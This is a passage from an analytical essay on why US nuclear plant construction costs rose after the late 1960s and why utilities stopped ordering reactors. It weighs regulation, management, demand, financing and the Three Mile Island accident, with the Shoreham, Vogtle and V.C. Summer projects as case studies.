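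Lawsuits delayed plants both before and during construction. The most important case concerned Calvert Cliffs, a plant that Baltimore's electric utility was building on Chesapeake Bay. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental harm of their major decisions. The AEC had decided that its licensing boards did not have to consider environmental questions unless someone raised them, and that it could rely on other agencies' judgements about water quality. In July 1971 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this broke the law. The AEC did not appeal, and rewrote its rules to require a full environmental review of each plant, including many that were partly built. For about a year and a half, its licensing of reactors nearly stopped.

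The Calvert Cliffs ruling was about environmental law, though it is often cited in the case against nuclear safety regulation. One of the main worries at the plant was the warm water it would release into the bay. The act behind the ruling also applied to highways and dams, but it affected reactors more than coal plants because every reactor needed a federal licence and most coal plants did not. The two Calvert Cliffs reactors opened in 1975 and 1977 and still run, but the ruling mattered a good deal to the industry as a whole. *Cost escalation in nuclear power*, a 1978 study from the California Institute of Technology, attributes the rise in costs before 1970 mainly to supply bottlenecks. It attributes the later rise mainly to changes in licensing that the plants' opponents brought about, including environmental reviews, antitrust reviews and stricter safety standards.

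All of this lengthened the schedule. United Engineers estimated that the time from starting a project to breaking ground rose from 16 months in 1967 to 54 months in 1980, and the time from breaking ground to testing the plant rose from 42 months to 70.

A longer schedule also means more interest. If a utility borrows the plant's cost of C dollars in n equal amounts, one at the end of each year, at an interest rate of r, its debt when the plant opens is:

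(C ÷ n) × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1) ÷ r

If the utility spends $4 billion over six years at 10 percent interest, its debt comes to about $5.1 billion. If it spreads the same spending over 12 years, the debt comes to about $7.1 billion, so the extra six years add $2 billion in interest for the same plant. The interest grows fastest at the end, when nearly all the money has been spent. Cohen says that each day of delay to a nearly finished plant typically cost more than $1 million. At 10 percent, a debt of $3.65 billion accrues that much interest a day.

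### What happened to 75 reactors

*An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (Energy Information Administration, 1986) tested whether delay and interest had caused most of the increase. If they had, faster licensing would have been the obvious cure. The study covered 75 reactors that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977. Utilities had reported their costs and schedules to the government twice a year, so the study could compare what each company expected with what happened. It converted all costs to 1982 dollars and separated the overnight cost from time-related costs, which were mainly interest and the rising relative prices of labour and materials.

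The total cost rose from about $700 per kilowatt for plants begun in 1966 and 1967 to about $3,100 for plants begun in 1974 and 1975. Of that $2,400 increase, $1,800 was in the overnight cost, meaning that the later plants took far more labour, materials and equipment to build. The remaining $600 came from interest and other effects of time.

Interest added less to real costs than the $4 billion example suggests because inflation was high. If a utility borrows at 10 percent while prices also rise by 10 percent, inflation cancels out the interest and the real rate is zero. The real interest rate on reactor construction was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. At a real rate of 4 percent, doubling the schedule in the example from six years to 12 would add about $0.6 billion in constant dollars instead of $2 billion. Real rates rose sharply after 1981, which raised costs for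 plants that were still unfinished.

The utilities' forecasts were also badly wrong. The costs below are averages in 1982 dollars per kilowatt, without interest.

| Construction began | Plants | First estimate | Actual cost | Months expected | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,407 | 59 | 132 |
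| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $2,132 | 74 | 112 |

(Eight of the plants in the last two groups were only about 90 percent complete, so their "actual" costs are late estimates.)

Even the first group of reactors cost twice what their owners had expected. Construction on them began before most of the new rules existed, though some rules arrived before it was finished. The owners' estimates also dated from the years when manufacturers were selling reactors below cost, so part of the overrun came from an unrealistically low starting price. That explains less of the overruns in the later groups, because utilities that broke ground in 1974 had watched costs rise for years and still expected to pay only about a quarter of what they finally spent.

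The researchers then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how cost varies with one factor when the others stay the same. Plants cost about 9 percent more for each year later that construction began, which doubles the cost over eight years. Each 1 percent increase in construction time was associated with a 1.2 percent higher cost. Construction times rose by 45 percent between the first group and the 1974–75 group, which would correspond to a further cost increase of a little over 50 percent. Together, these two factors account for a roughly threefold rise in cost, compared with a total rise of nearly fourfold.

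Neither factor is a direct measure of regulation. The researchers did not have one, so they used the date construction began to represent the rules then in force. The estimated increase of 9 percent a year therefore also includes the effects of everything else that changed steadily over the period, such as the industry's experience. Regulation must have raised costs by more than 9 percent a year if experience lowered them, but by less if other changes also raised them.

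Long construction times are similarly hard to attribute to regulation alone. A longer build exposes a plant to more new rules, which cause rework and delay it further. But a badly managed site also runs late, with idle workers, low morale and repeated hiring. The Energy Information Administration said its data could not separate costs due to managers from costs due to regulatory changes. It did find that utilities that managed construction themselves built for about 35 percent less than those that hired an outside manager, even though both groups had to satisfy the NRC.

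### A critic and a defender

Komanoff was the best-known critic of nuclear economics when he published *Power Plant Cost Escalation* in 1981. He analysed 46 reactors completed between 1971 and 1978 alongside 116 coal units to see how each technology's costs had changed and why. In Komanoff (2026), *Nuclear Power*, he recalls telling a huge anti-nuclear rally in 1979 that American nuclear power was finished. He now supports building more reactors, so nobody can dismiss his current views as those of a lifelong opponent.

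Komanoff thought regulation played a large part in the rise, and that much of the regulation was justified. As utilities built more reactors, engineers found more faults, and the chance of an accident somewhere in the country grew. If regulators will accept one serious accident in a century, each of ten reactors can have a risk of one in 1,000 a year, but each of 100 reactors must be ten times safer. Komanoff therefore used the industry's size to help explain the rise in costs, on the theory that regulators tightened the rules to stop the total danger from growing with the industry.

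This may well describe how regulators thought, but it is a poor reason for the rules. A hundred reactors also produce ten times as much electricity as ten, and replace ten times as much coal. If society accepts a certain risk for one reactor's output, it isn't obvious why the hundredth should meet a much higher standard than the first. Komanoff has a better argument where experience revealed a fault that engineers had not known about, as it did at Browns Ferry.

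The industry did not deny that regulation was the problem. In the Christian Science Monitor's *King Coal* (1981), a spokesman for the industry's trade association praised Komanoff's account of its difficulties but expected reactor costs to level off. They kept rising. Phung objected in *Two views of the comparative escalation of nuclear and coal-fired power plant costs* that critics like Komanoff ignored rising costs elsewhere in the economy. The objection is fair for prices in current dollars, but it cannot explain why reactors became so much more expensive relative to coal plants. Komanoff later wrote in *Science Meets Dismal Subject* that nuclear advocates had failed to foresee most of a sixfold growth in real costs, which he traced to the greater complexity and scope of new reactors and to regulation.

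Cohen calculates that regulatory ratcheting, "quite aside from the effects of inflation, quadrupled the cost" of a reactor. He multiplies two doublings to get this figure. The overnight cost, corrected for inflation, roughly doubled between the early 1970s and 1980, and he says the longer schedule, 12 years instead of seven, doubled the final cost again.

The second doubling is too large because it includes the effects of inflation after all. In the estimates Cohen uses, interest and rising prices multiplied the cost of a plant begun in 1973 by 1.45, when inflation was 4 percent and construction took eight years. They multiplied the cost of a plant begun in 1980 by 3.2, when inflation was 12 percent and construction took 12 years. At the 1973 yearly rate, extending construction from seven years to 12 would have added roughly a quarter to the cost, compared with about 60 percent at the 1980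 rate. The Federal Reserve and the oil-exporting countries contributed more to the rest of the increase than the NRC did. Using the 1973 rate, the cost rises to about two and a half times its original level, rather than Cohen's four times, and even that assumes that regulators caused all of the delay and all of the real rise in the overnight cost.

His own data cast doubt on that assumption. United Engineers made separate estimates for the median plant and for a small group of the cheapest plants. Materials cost almost the same in both. But in 1987 labour cost about $1,520 per kilowatt at the median plant and $660 at the cheapest plants. The gap was widest in field supervision, which cost the median plant nearly five times as much. Between 1976 and 1988 the real cost of the median plant rose by a factor of about 2.4, while the cost of the cheapest plants rose about 35 percent and that of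 coal plants about 25 percent.

Some builders completed reactors much more cheaply under the same rules, which suggests that the rules alone did not make reactors unaffordable. Cohen replies that the rules affected some plants more than others. Reactors with small containment buildings had less room for extra equipment, opponents delayed some plants and ignored others, and some builders anticipated the NRC's changes by keeping in close touch with it. He also concedes that the ability of supervisors and designers to cope may have mattered most. Regulators probably made reactors difficult to build, and management then determined how much that difficulty added to the cost.

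### What the money paid for

The study by Eash-Gates and colleagues, most of them at MIT, is the most detailed attempt to trace the increase to particular parts of a plant. They first looked at overnight costs for 107 American reactors. Engineers usually expect a technology's unit cost to fall by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time the total amount built doubles. For American reactors the learning rate was minus 115 percent, meaning that costs rose to 2.15 times their previous level with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity.

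Costs rose within each of the four standard reactor designs that American utilities had built in large numbers, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. The researchers looked at each design separately to test whether costs had risen because utilities kept changing designs and so never had a chance to learn. But plants that shared a reactor model still differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened if utilities had built identical stations.

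They then divided the cost of one Westinghouse design into 61 accounts, from the reactor to payroll taxes. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the increase was in indirect costs, such as head-office engineering, on-site supervision, temporary buildings and insurance. The rest was in direct costs for the materials, equipment and labour that went into the plant itself. This breakdown comes from the same United Engineers database that Cohen used, so it does not independently confirm his finding that professional labour had become the main problem.

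The 72 percent figure doesn't show how much regulation cost, because an engineer's salary appears in the same account whether she is redesigning a pipe to meet a new rule or correcting her company's own mistake. The database's last edition, from 1988, listed several reasons for the increase, including new safety rules, designers' reactions to them, constant redesign, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. Most of these involve regulation in some way, but several also involve how companies responded to it.

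To examine the causes, the researchers modeled one component in detail, the steel and concrete containment building around the reactor. Its design stayed the same between 1976 and 1987, but workers installed steel about 40 percent more slowly and concrete about 50 percent more slowly. Productivity across American construction fell by only about 14 percent over the longer period they studied. Productivity on containment buildings fell most sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island, which is good evidence that the regulatory response to the accident mattered.

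Other evidence from the building sites points to poor management. In one survey, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours. They attributed 27 percent of the lost time to missing materials and tools, shortages that no safety rule required.

The researchers attributed roughly 30 percent of the containment building's cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to interference from on-site safety oversight, and about the same share to research and development, which includes new designs. Some of the redesign was also for safety. They attributed most of the remainder to what they call "worsening despite doing", a decline in performance that no regulation directly required. These shares rest on judgement, because the researchers had to decide what caused each change in the model, using patents, journal articles and worker surveys.

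The estimate that about 30 percent of the fall in productivity came from regulatory safety concerns covers one building, whose direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. The researchers reasonably think their findings may shed light on other structures built on site, but they did not measure regulation's share for the whole plant. People often misquote the figure. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Costs* repeats it without saying that it was for one building. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* is more careful and says only that changes in safety rules could account for some of the excess.

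### Why nobody can give a percentage

Regulation and management each affected how much the other added to costs, so it may not be possible to divide the increase between them. Suppose a new rule would cost a well-run project $100 million and a badly run one $400 million. Comparing the badly run project with the same project without the rule puts the cost of regulation at $400 million. Comparing it with a well-run project under the same rule puts the cost of bad management at $300 million. Both calculations are correct, but adding them gives $700 million because $300 million is counted twice.

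Another difficulty is that some of the spending was necessary. The cost of separating cables after the Browns Ferry fire counts as regulatory because the NRC ordered it, but a sensible owner would have done much of the same work anyway to protect an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Cohen accepts the improvements prompted by Three Mile Island, which he estimates added only a few percent to the cost of a plant. He thinks most of the other new requirements responded to public fear rather than new evidence. Engineers told him privately that the additions had not made plants safer, since more pipes and wires also meant more things that could fail. Cohen says the balance between the added protection and the added chances of failure is difficult to judge.

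Reactors would be expensive to make safe under any regulator. Vernon (2025), in *A Nuclear Fission Regulatory Blank Slate*, points out that a reactor continues to produce heat after it shuts down, so its owner must be able to cool it at all times, even during an earthquake or a flood. Neutrons damage metals and make some of them radioactive, which limits the materials engineers can use. He says a nuclear plant employs 20 times as many people as a gas plant of the same size, and that the NRC is only part of the reason. Because these facts were as true in 1970 as in 1985, they help to explain why reactors are expensive but not why their cost quadrupled.

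Together, the studies suggest that regulation was a large cause of the increase, and quite possibly the largest, if "regulation" includes environmental reviews and companies' reactions to changing rules. They don't support Cohen's claim that regulation caused nearly all of the increase beyond inflation, nor do they justify treating 30 percent as the true figure.

Regulation could have been decisive even if it caused a smaller share of the cost increase. According to Multinational Monitor (1986), a nuclear plant could cost 20 to 40 percent more to build than a coal plant and still produce electricity at the same lifetime cost, because its fuel was cheaper. For example, a coal plant might cost $1,000 per kilowatt and a reactor $2,000, of which $700 is due to regulation. Without that $700, the reactor would cost $1,300 and a utility might choose it. But $700 of waste by the builders would have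 made the same difference. Either regulation or bad management would have been enough to lose the order, so calling one of them the main reason would be arbitrary.

### How much was due to ALARA or LNT?

Critics of nuclear regulation often single out the ALARA rule on radiation doses and the linear no-threshold model (LNT) behind it. Jack Devanney, who founded the reactor company Thorcon, argues in *Where did the turnkey contracts go* that costs are bound to rise under such a rule because builders never know what will satisfy it. His example, from the Vogtle plant in Georgia, is a change to the rule on aircraft impacts. This supports his complaint that requirements keep changing, but the aircraft rule is meant to protect reactors from plane crashes, not to limit small routine doses.

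Many of the expensive changes of the 1970s, such as emergency cooling, earthquake supports, fire barriers and quality checks on welds, were meant to prevent serious accidents. A regulator who believed that small doses of radiation were harmless would still want most of them. ALARA applies more directly to filters, shielding, waste treatment and the layout of rooms where people work. Neither the Energy Information Administration nor Eash-Gates and colleagues measured the cost of these features separately, so their results can't show how much ALARA added to costs.

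The rule also limited how much utilities had to spend to reduce routine releases from a plant. In 1975 the NRC adopted the stricter release standards that the AEC had proposed in 1971. It required further equipment only if the equipment cost less than $1,000 for each rem it cut from the combined dose of everyone living within 50 miles. A filter that cut the combined dose by 10 rem a year was therefore required only if it cost less than $10,000 a year. Most plants were already releasing far less than the old rules allowed, so limits on routine releases are unlikely to account for much of a cost increase of $1,800 per kilowatt.

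LNT could have had a larger indirect effect. A severe accident might give small doses to millions of people. A regulator who accepts LNT expects many cancers from such an accident, and will accept higher costs to prevent it than one who thinks small doses are harmless. Devanney wants to replace LNT with a model in which low doses do much less harm, and to put a buffer zone around each plant. Vernon explains that this could allow simpler designs, which might save a lot of money on new reactors. But the proposal would change the whole approach to safety, and we can't use its potential savings to estimate how much LNT added to the cost of plants in the 1970s.

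### A finished plant that never opened

Most reactors received their licences, but late and over budget. Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island, is the best-known exception. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in the mid-1960s at an estimated cost of less than $100 million, then enlarged the design by about half. In late 1980, a research institute for state utility regulators expected the plant to cost at least five times the first estimate (NRRI 1980). It had cost more than $5 billion by the time the company gave it up.

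Opponents delayed Shoreham from the start. Cohen says they held up its construction permit for three years by turning the hearings into "a circus", with days of reading aloud from newspapers and an expert witness who falsely claimed to have doctorates. His account is partisan and leaves out the company's own failures. In 1985 the state's utility regulators found that the company had wasted about $1.4 billion through mismanagement.

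A rule about evacuation finally stopped the Shoreham plant. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required a plan to protect everyone within about ten miles of a reactor, and it expected local officials to take part in drills. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that no plan could get people safely off a long, crowded island and refused to cooperate, and the governor, Mario Cuomo, took its side. The NRC allowed the company to test the reactor at low power, and later decided to assume that the police would help in a real emergency whatever officials said beforehand. It issued a full operating licence in April 1989. By then the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for $1 to be dismantled, and Long Island's customers paid for much of the plant through their electricity bills.

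Shoreham is a poor example of an overcautious safety agency, because the NRC reinterpreted its own rule to let the plant run. The mistake was to make a licence depend on help from local politicians who had strong reasons to withhold it. Massachusetts also withheld its help to try to stop Seabrook, just over its border in New Hampshire. According to Cohen, this delayed the finished plant by about three years and added $1 billion to its cost. Seabrook opened in 1990 and is still running.

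The dispute also came too late to explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, though it gave them another reason not to start again. Better engineering could reduce rework and delay, but it couldn't make a county hold a drill. If a utility thought a new $5 billion plant had even a 5 percent chance of ending up like Shoreham, its expected loss was $250 million.

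## What else stopped American utilities from ordering reactors?

American utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973 and four in 1975. These counts and the ones below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* and include a few reactors that government agencies ordered.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–65 | 29 | 0 |
| 1966–69 | 74 | 0 |
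| 1970 | 14 | 0 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |
| 1983–95 | 0 | 23 |
| Total | 259 | 124 |

Orders had already collapsed to two reactors a year by 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. At least 53 of the 124 cancellations also came before the accident, and Hultman and Koomey (2013) likewise put the share at about 40 percent. The accident may still have prevented a recovery in orders.

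The number of reactors licensed to run in the United States rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990. A reactor took about ten years to build, so utilities were still finishing plants long after they had lost interest in new ones. Some researchers still treat the accident as the turning point, and Poberejsky and Gex (2024) are mistaken when they argue that it "halted the growth of the US reactor fleet".

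The timing of reactor orders also fits poorly with the claim that regulation stopped them. The Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971 nearly stopped reactor licensing for a year and a half, and the AEC spent 1972 and much of 1973 in public hearings over whether its safety rules worked. Yet utilities ordered 80 reactors in 1972 and 1973, more than in any other two years. They probably had not yet seen what the new rules would cost them, which could explain why they kept ordering, but not why orders dropped suddenly after 1974.

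### Demand

Peak demand for electricity grew by 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972. Then the Arab oil embargo raised fuel prices and helped bring on a recession, and growth averaged only 2.6 percent a year from 1973 to 1982. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's study for Congress, *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), gives these figures and reports that most utilities had forecast demand by simply extending the earlier trend, without considering how higher prices or a weaker economy would affect it.

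A small change in the growth rate of demand makes a large difference to how much capacity a utility needs after the ten years it takes to build a reactor. Suppose a utility's customers need 10,000 megawatts at the busiest hour of the year. At 7.1 percent growth they will need about 19,900 megawatts ten years later, and at 2.6 percent about 12,900. The difference of 7,000 megawatts is roughly the output of seven large reactors.

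By the end of September 1974, less than a year after the embargo began, utilities had deferred 70 reactors already on order, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The speed of these deferrals suggests that the embargo and the recession caused them, since new safety rules raised costs gradually over years of construction.

Utilities also soon had more power stations than they needed. They normally keep 15 to 20 percent more capacity than their customers use at the busiest hour. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, Koomey calculates that this margin jumped to 27 percent in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, then stayed between 30 and 41 percent until 1984. Utilities would have had little reason to order many plants of any kind in those years, even under much lighter safety rules.

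But weak demand doesn't explain why reactors did so much worse than coal plants. Between 1972 and 1982 utilities cancelled 100 reactors but only 39 coal, oil or gas plants. They still planned to open 43,000 megawatts of coal plants between 1988 and 1991, compared with 11,000 megawatts of reactors. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes the difference to construction costs, which had risen more than fivefold after inflation for reactors and about threefold for coal plants, and to construction time, which was 40 to 50 percent shorter for coal plants. Regulation caused much of the rise in reactor costs, so it probably influenced which plants utilities gave up when they had too many.

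### Money

Reactors were hard to finance in the 1970s even though interest rates were often low after adjusting for inflation. Utilities had to pay their interest in cash, and the terms of their existing bonds usually barred them from issuing more unless they earned about twice their interest bill. Inflation raised that bill quickly, while the state commissions that set electricity prices were slow to approve increases. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), the average utility earned 5.5 times its interest bill in 1965 and 2.6 times in 1980.

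Some of those earnings were not cash. Commissions generally let a utility charge customers for a plant only after it began to run. Until then, the utility could record a return on the money tied up in construction but could not collect it. In 1980 investor-owned utilities reported $10.7 billion in net income, including $4.4 billion in these uncollected returns.

Selling shares was no better. By 1980 the average utility's stock sold for about 70 percent of its book value, the value of the company's assets in its accounts. At a market price of $7, a utility with 100 shares, each with a book value of $10 and earning $1.20 a year, would have to sell another 100 shares to raise $700 for a new plant. If the plant earned the same 12 percent as the utility's existing assets, total profit would rise from $120 to $204, but earnings per share would fall to $1.02, leaving the existing shareholders worse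 off than if the plant had not been built.

Shareholders could therefore gain when a utility cancelled a plant that was good for its customers. The Energy Information Administration thought many cancelled reactors would have saved customers money by replacing stations that burned expensive oil and gas. Commissions also reduced the losses from cancelling by letting utilities recover most of their spending on abandoned plants from customers and taxpayers. Commissions became much tougher in the 1980s, when New York's found $1.4 billion of waste at Shoreham. That gave utilities a good reason not to order reactors in 1985, but it happened too late to explain their decisions in 1975.

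Interest rates peaked at around 20 percent in 1980 and 1981, which helps to explain the 42 reactor cancellations from 1980 to 1982. But the interest rate on new utility bonds had already nearly doubled between 1965 and 1970, and the ordering boom continued for another four years. High rates did the most damage to companies with half-built plants and slowing sales.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, provides rough evidence that weak demand could stop a reactor even when money was available. TVA had no shareholders to satisfy and could still borrow, but it cancelled four reactors in 1982. It had cut its demand forecasts so far that it would not need some of the others for many years, and preserving them half-built would have been costly.

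State commissions were regulators too, but their job was to protect customers from a monopoly's prices. If they left utilities short of cash, that was a failure of price control and is little evidence about the effects of strict safety rules.

### Utilities that bought before they knew how to build

In 1978, Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian published *Light Water*, a history of how companies sold the light-water reactor. Its subtitle, *How the Nuclear Dream Dissolved*, reflects the trouble the industry was in before Three Mile Island. Both men had worked with nuclear programmes for 15 years and thought the world needed nuclear power. Reid (1979) summarises their account of what they call the "Great Bandwagon Market" in a review for the Texas Observer.

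In the 1960s, two manufacturers sold nuclear plants at fixed prices. They had set those prices before anyone had built such plants, but buyers took them as proof that reactors were cheap. Other utilities then ordered reactors without a price guarantee, and two more manufacturers entered the market and tried to underbid the first two. Manufacturers said that experience would lower costs and make estimates more accurate, but Bupp and Derian found that companies underestimated the cost of reactors they ordered in the early 1970s as badly as they had for earlier ones.

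Koomey adds that many builders broke ground with as little as 10 percent of the design complete. The AEC allowed this by granting construction permits for unfinished designs. A builder that starts this early has to redo work when its own engineers finish a drawing that conflicts with what is already built, or when a regulator changes a rule.

In *Collapse of an Industry* (1988), the sociologist John Campbell looks at why the industry and the government never fixed such problems. The failures he examines include the lack of standard designs and the AEC's inability to settle on a safety policy. These two were connected because each utility could choose its own manufacturer, engineers and layout, so reviewers had to start again with almost every plant, and a change that suited one plant might not suit the next.

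The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency in the Pacific Northwest, was an extreme case. It had built a small hydroelectric dam and a generating plant beside a government reactor before it took on five large reactors of three different designs at once in the 1970s. Its cost estimate for the five rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion, while the region's demand for electricity fell far short of the forecast. The agency cancelled two of the reactors in January 1982 and defaulted the next year on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history. Only one of the five ever opened. Changing safety rules added to the cost, but they did not cause an inexperienced agency to start five reactors at once or to rely on a forecast that was far too high.

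### The reasons utilities gave

The Energy Information Administration's 1983 study also collected the reasons for 100 cancellations, mostly from the utilities, which often gave more than one. Lower demand forecasts contributed to 52 cancellations, difficulty raising money to 44, and regulatory changes and uncertainty to 38. In 18 cases the plant had lost its cost advantage over the alternatives, and in six a state refused to certify it. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, also listed slower demand first in *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), followed by financing problems and then a slow, uncoordinated regulatory system.

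No utility gave regulation as its only reason, whereas lack of money was the only reason given for five reactors. But a safety rule rarely stops a plant directly. It makes the plant more expensive and delays it, and the utility then reports that it can't raise the money or that coal is cheaper. Regulation must therefore have played a part in some of the 44 financial cases.

Utilities were also unlikely to say in the survey that they had managed a project badly, because commissions let them recover only what they had spent prudently. Falling demand and changing rules were safer to blame because both came from outside the company. The survey is good evidence that demand and finance mattered a great deal, but it doesn't show precisely how they ranked against regulation, and it is nearly useless for judging management.

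### How the AEC lost the public's trust

The AEC's job of promoting nuclear power made it reluctant to publish bad news. In 1964 it asked scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory to update an earlier study of what a severe reactor accident could do. They found that the worst case was now more severe because reactors were much larger. Their working papers mentioned as many as 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not release the papers until 1973, when critics threatened to sue. It could have explained that the calculation assumed the safety systems failed and did not estimate how likely that was. Hiding the results for eight years made them look like an admission that reactors were unsafe.

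The hearings on emergency cooling did more harm. The AEC had issued its new cooling criteria in 1971, soon after the discouraging test in Idaho, and critics challenged them. In January 1972 it opened hearings that it expected to last a few weeks, but they continued into the summer of 1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages. The Union of Concerned Scientists, then a small group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, cross-examined the AEC's witnesses, and several of the government's own experts said they doubted the criteria. Internal documents showed that some AEC staff had advised against adopting them.

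At the end of 1973 the AEC tightened the criteria modestly. Among other changes, it lowered the temperature limit for the metal around the fuel in a calculated accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Larger tests later in the decade suggested that emergency cooling worked better than the critics had feared, and in 1988 the NRC let companies use more realistic calculations. So the AEC may have been right about the equipment. But it had licensed dozens of large reactors before it had this evidence, and by the time the evidence arrived, many people no longer believed the AEC.

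This history supports the claim that lax oversight in the 1960s helped produce strict oversight in the 1970s, which complicates the case against regulators. If the AEC had tested emergency cooling and settled rules for separating cables before it issued permits, builders would have avoided much of the expensive rework of the 1970s. Congress abolished the AEC partly because of its reputation, and the NRC opened in 1975 under pressure to prove that it was different.

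Some tightening of reactor rules would have come even if the AEC had been stricter from the start. In 1970 President Nixon set up the Environmental Protection Agency and Congress passed a much stronger Clean Air Act. Coal plants, which the AEC did not regulate, soon faced expensive new rules too. A stricter AEC might also have ended the boom earlier, by making reactors look as costly in 1966 as they turned out to be. The country would then have avoided many of its abandoned plants, but it might also have ended up with fewer working ones. The AEC's early laxity probably explains a good part of the rework and distrust, but less of the general rise in standards.

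### What Three Mile Island changed

Time's 1983 article *Four years after the big scare, nuclear power remains troubled* described the industry as "barely progressing before the incident". The accident still made the industry's situation worse in three ways.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC issued no operating licences for ten months, then required emergency plans, better control rooms and more operator training. Koomey finds that reactors begun in 1973 and 1974 had the longest minimum construction times, and suggests that by 1979 they were too far along to modify easily. He thinks some tightening of the rules was justified. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also said that much had to change, but warned that rules so numerous and complicated could harm safety, because companies came to treat compliance as the goal.

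The Three Mile Island accident also changed public opinion. Polls in the mid-1970s generally found that more Americans supported building reactors than opposed it, but by the early 1980s opponents outnumbered supporters. The political scientist David Victor, on KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, says that the accident, more than anything else, shattered public confidence. The industry responded by setting up its own inspection body.

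The accident also frightened investors. The damaged reactor had been in commercial service for only three months. The accident killed nobody, but it destroyed the plant, left a cleanup bill of about $1 billion and nearly bankrupted the owner. The Office of Technology Assessment put the financial risk of a disabling accident at several billion dollars or more, of which insurance covered only a fraction. A sensible investor would have demanded a higher return after 1979 even if the NRC had not changed any rules.

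### Why orders did not come back

By the late 1980s the surplus of power stations was shrinking, but the electricity business had changed. A 1978 law, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, required utilities to buy power from certain independent producers. Annual output from non-utility generators rose from 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to almost 400 billion in 1995. Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner whom Koomey quotes, says that reactor construction stopped because the law created competitive markets, in which investors rather than customers had to bear the risk of overruns. But orders had collapsed three years before the law passed, so competition is a much better explanation of why they stayed near zero than of why they fell.

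Amory Lovins, a long-standing critic of nuclear power, argues in *The economics of a US civilian nuclear phase-out* (2013) that reactors cost too much to build in competitive power markets, which by then covered three-fifths of American electricity. The attempted revival of the 2000s supports his argument. In 2005 Congress offered builders loan guarantees, tax credits and insurance against licensing delays. The NRC eventually issued one-step combined licences for 14 reactors, but companies began serious construction on only four and finished two.

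Cheap gas was a large part of the reason utilities didn't order reactors. Drillers learned to extract gas from shale, and the average price fell from almost $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to less than $3 in 2012. A modern gas plant burns about 7 million British thermal units to make a megawatt-hour of electricity, so its fuel cost per megawatt-hour fell from about $62 to $19. Low gas prices hurt even reactors that had been licensed and running for decades. Physics Today lists gas prices among the reasons for the projected decline in American nuclear capacity, and notes that Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor closed in 2019 with 15 years left on its licence.

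Companies did not think 10 of the 14 licensed reactors were worth starting, even after they had paid for the NRC's review and knew what the agency would let them build. This weakens the argument that lighter rules would have made reactors cheap enough to compete.

### Vogtle and V.C. Summer

The four reactors that companies did start were in Georgia and South Carolina, where utilities still had captive customers. Both states let the utilities charge those customers for financing before the plants opened. All four reactors used Westinghouse's AP1000 design and the one-step licence, which the NRC had created to avoid the surprise rule changes of the 1970s. If changing rules had been the main problem, these projects should have gone much better.

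| | Vogtle 3 and 4 (Georgia) | V.C. Summer 2 and 3 (South Carolina) |
|---|---|---|
| NRC licence | February 2012 | March 2012 |
| First budget | About $14 billion | About $10 billion |
| Planned opening | 2016 and 2017 | 2016 and 2019 |
| Result | Opened July 2023 and April 2024 | Owners gave up in July 2017 |
| Cost | About $35 billion | About $9 billion spent |

(The Vogtle total includes financing, and $3.7 billion that Westinghouse's parent company, Toshiba, paid the owners to settle its guarantees. Dalton (2025), in *US Continues To Operate Largest Fleet Of Commercial Nuclear Plants In World*, gives the opening dates.)

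The problems resembled those of the 1960s. Westinghouse had a certified design but had not finished the detailed drawings that crews needed. A Louisiana factory with little nuclear experience was supposed to build large parts of each plant as modules, and it delivered them late and with defects. Westinghouse had also accepted much of the risk of cost overruns, as it had with its fixed-price plants 50 years earlier, and this time the losses drove it into bankruptcy in March 2017.

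The owners of the Summer project in South Carolina had known for more than a year that it was in trouble. In early 2016 the engineering firm Bechtel told them that the schedule was unrealistic, the engineering unfinished and the oversight weak, but they did not publish its findings. Kevin Marsh, the main owner's chief executive, later pleaded guilty to fraud for misleading investors and customers about the project, and went to prison for two years.

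The owners of the Vogtle project in Georgia carried on building. Independent monitors working for the state repeatedly criticised their schedules as too optimistic. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* reports 800 cases of COVID-19 among the workforce. In 2021 the NRC found that crews at Vogtle 3 had run some safety cables too close to others, and the crews had to redo the work. The danger of placing cables too close together had been well known since the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry.

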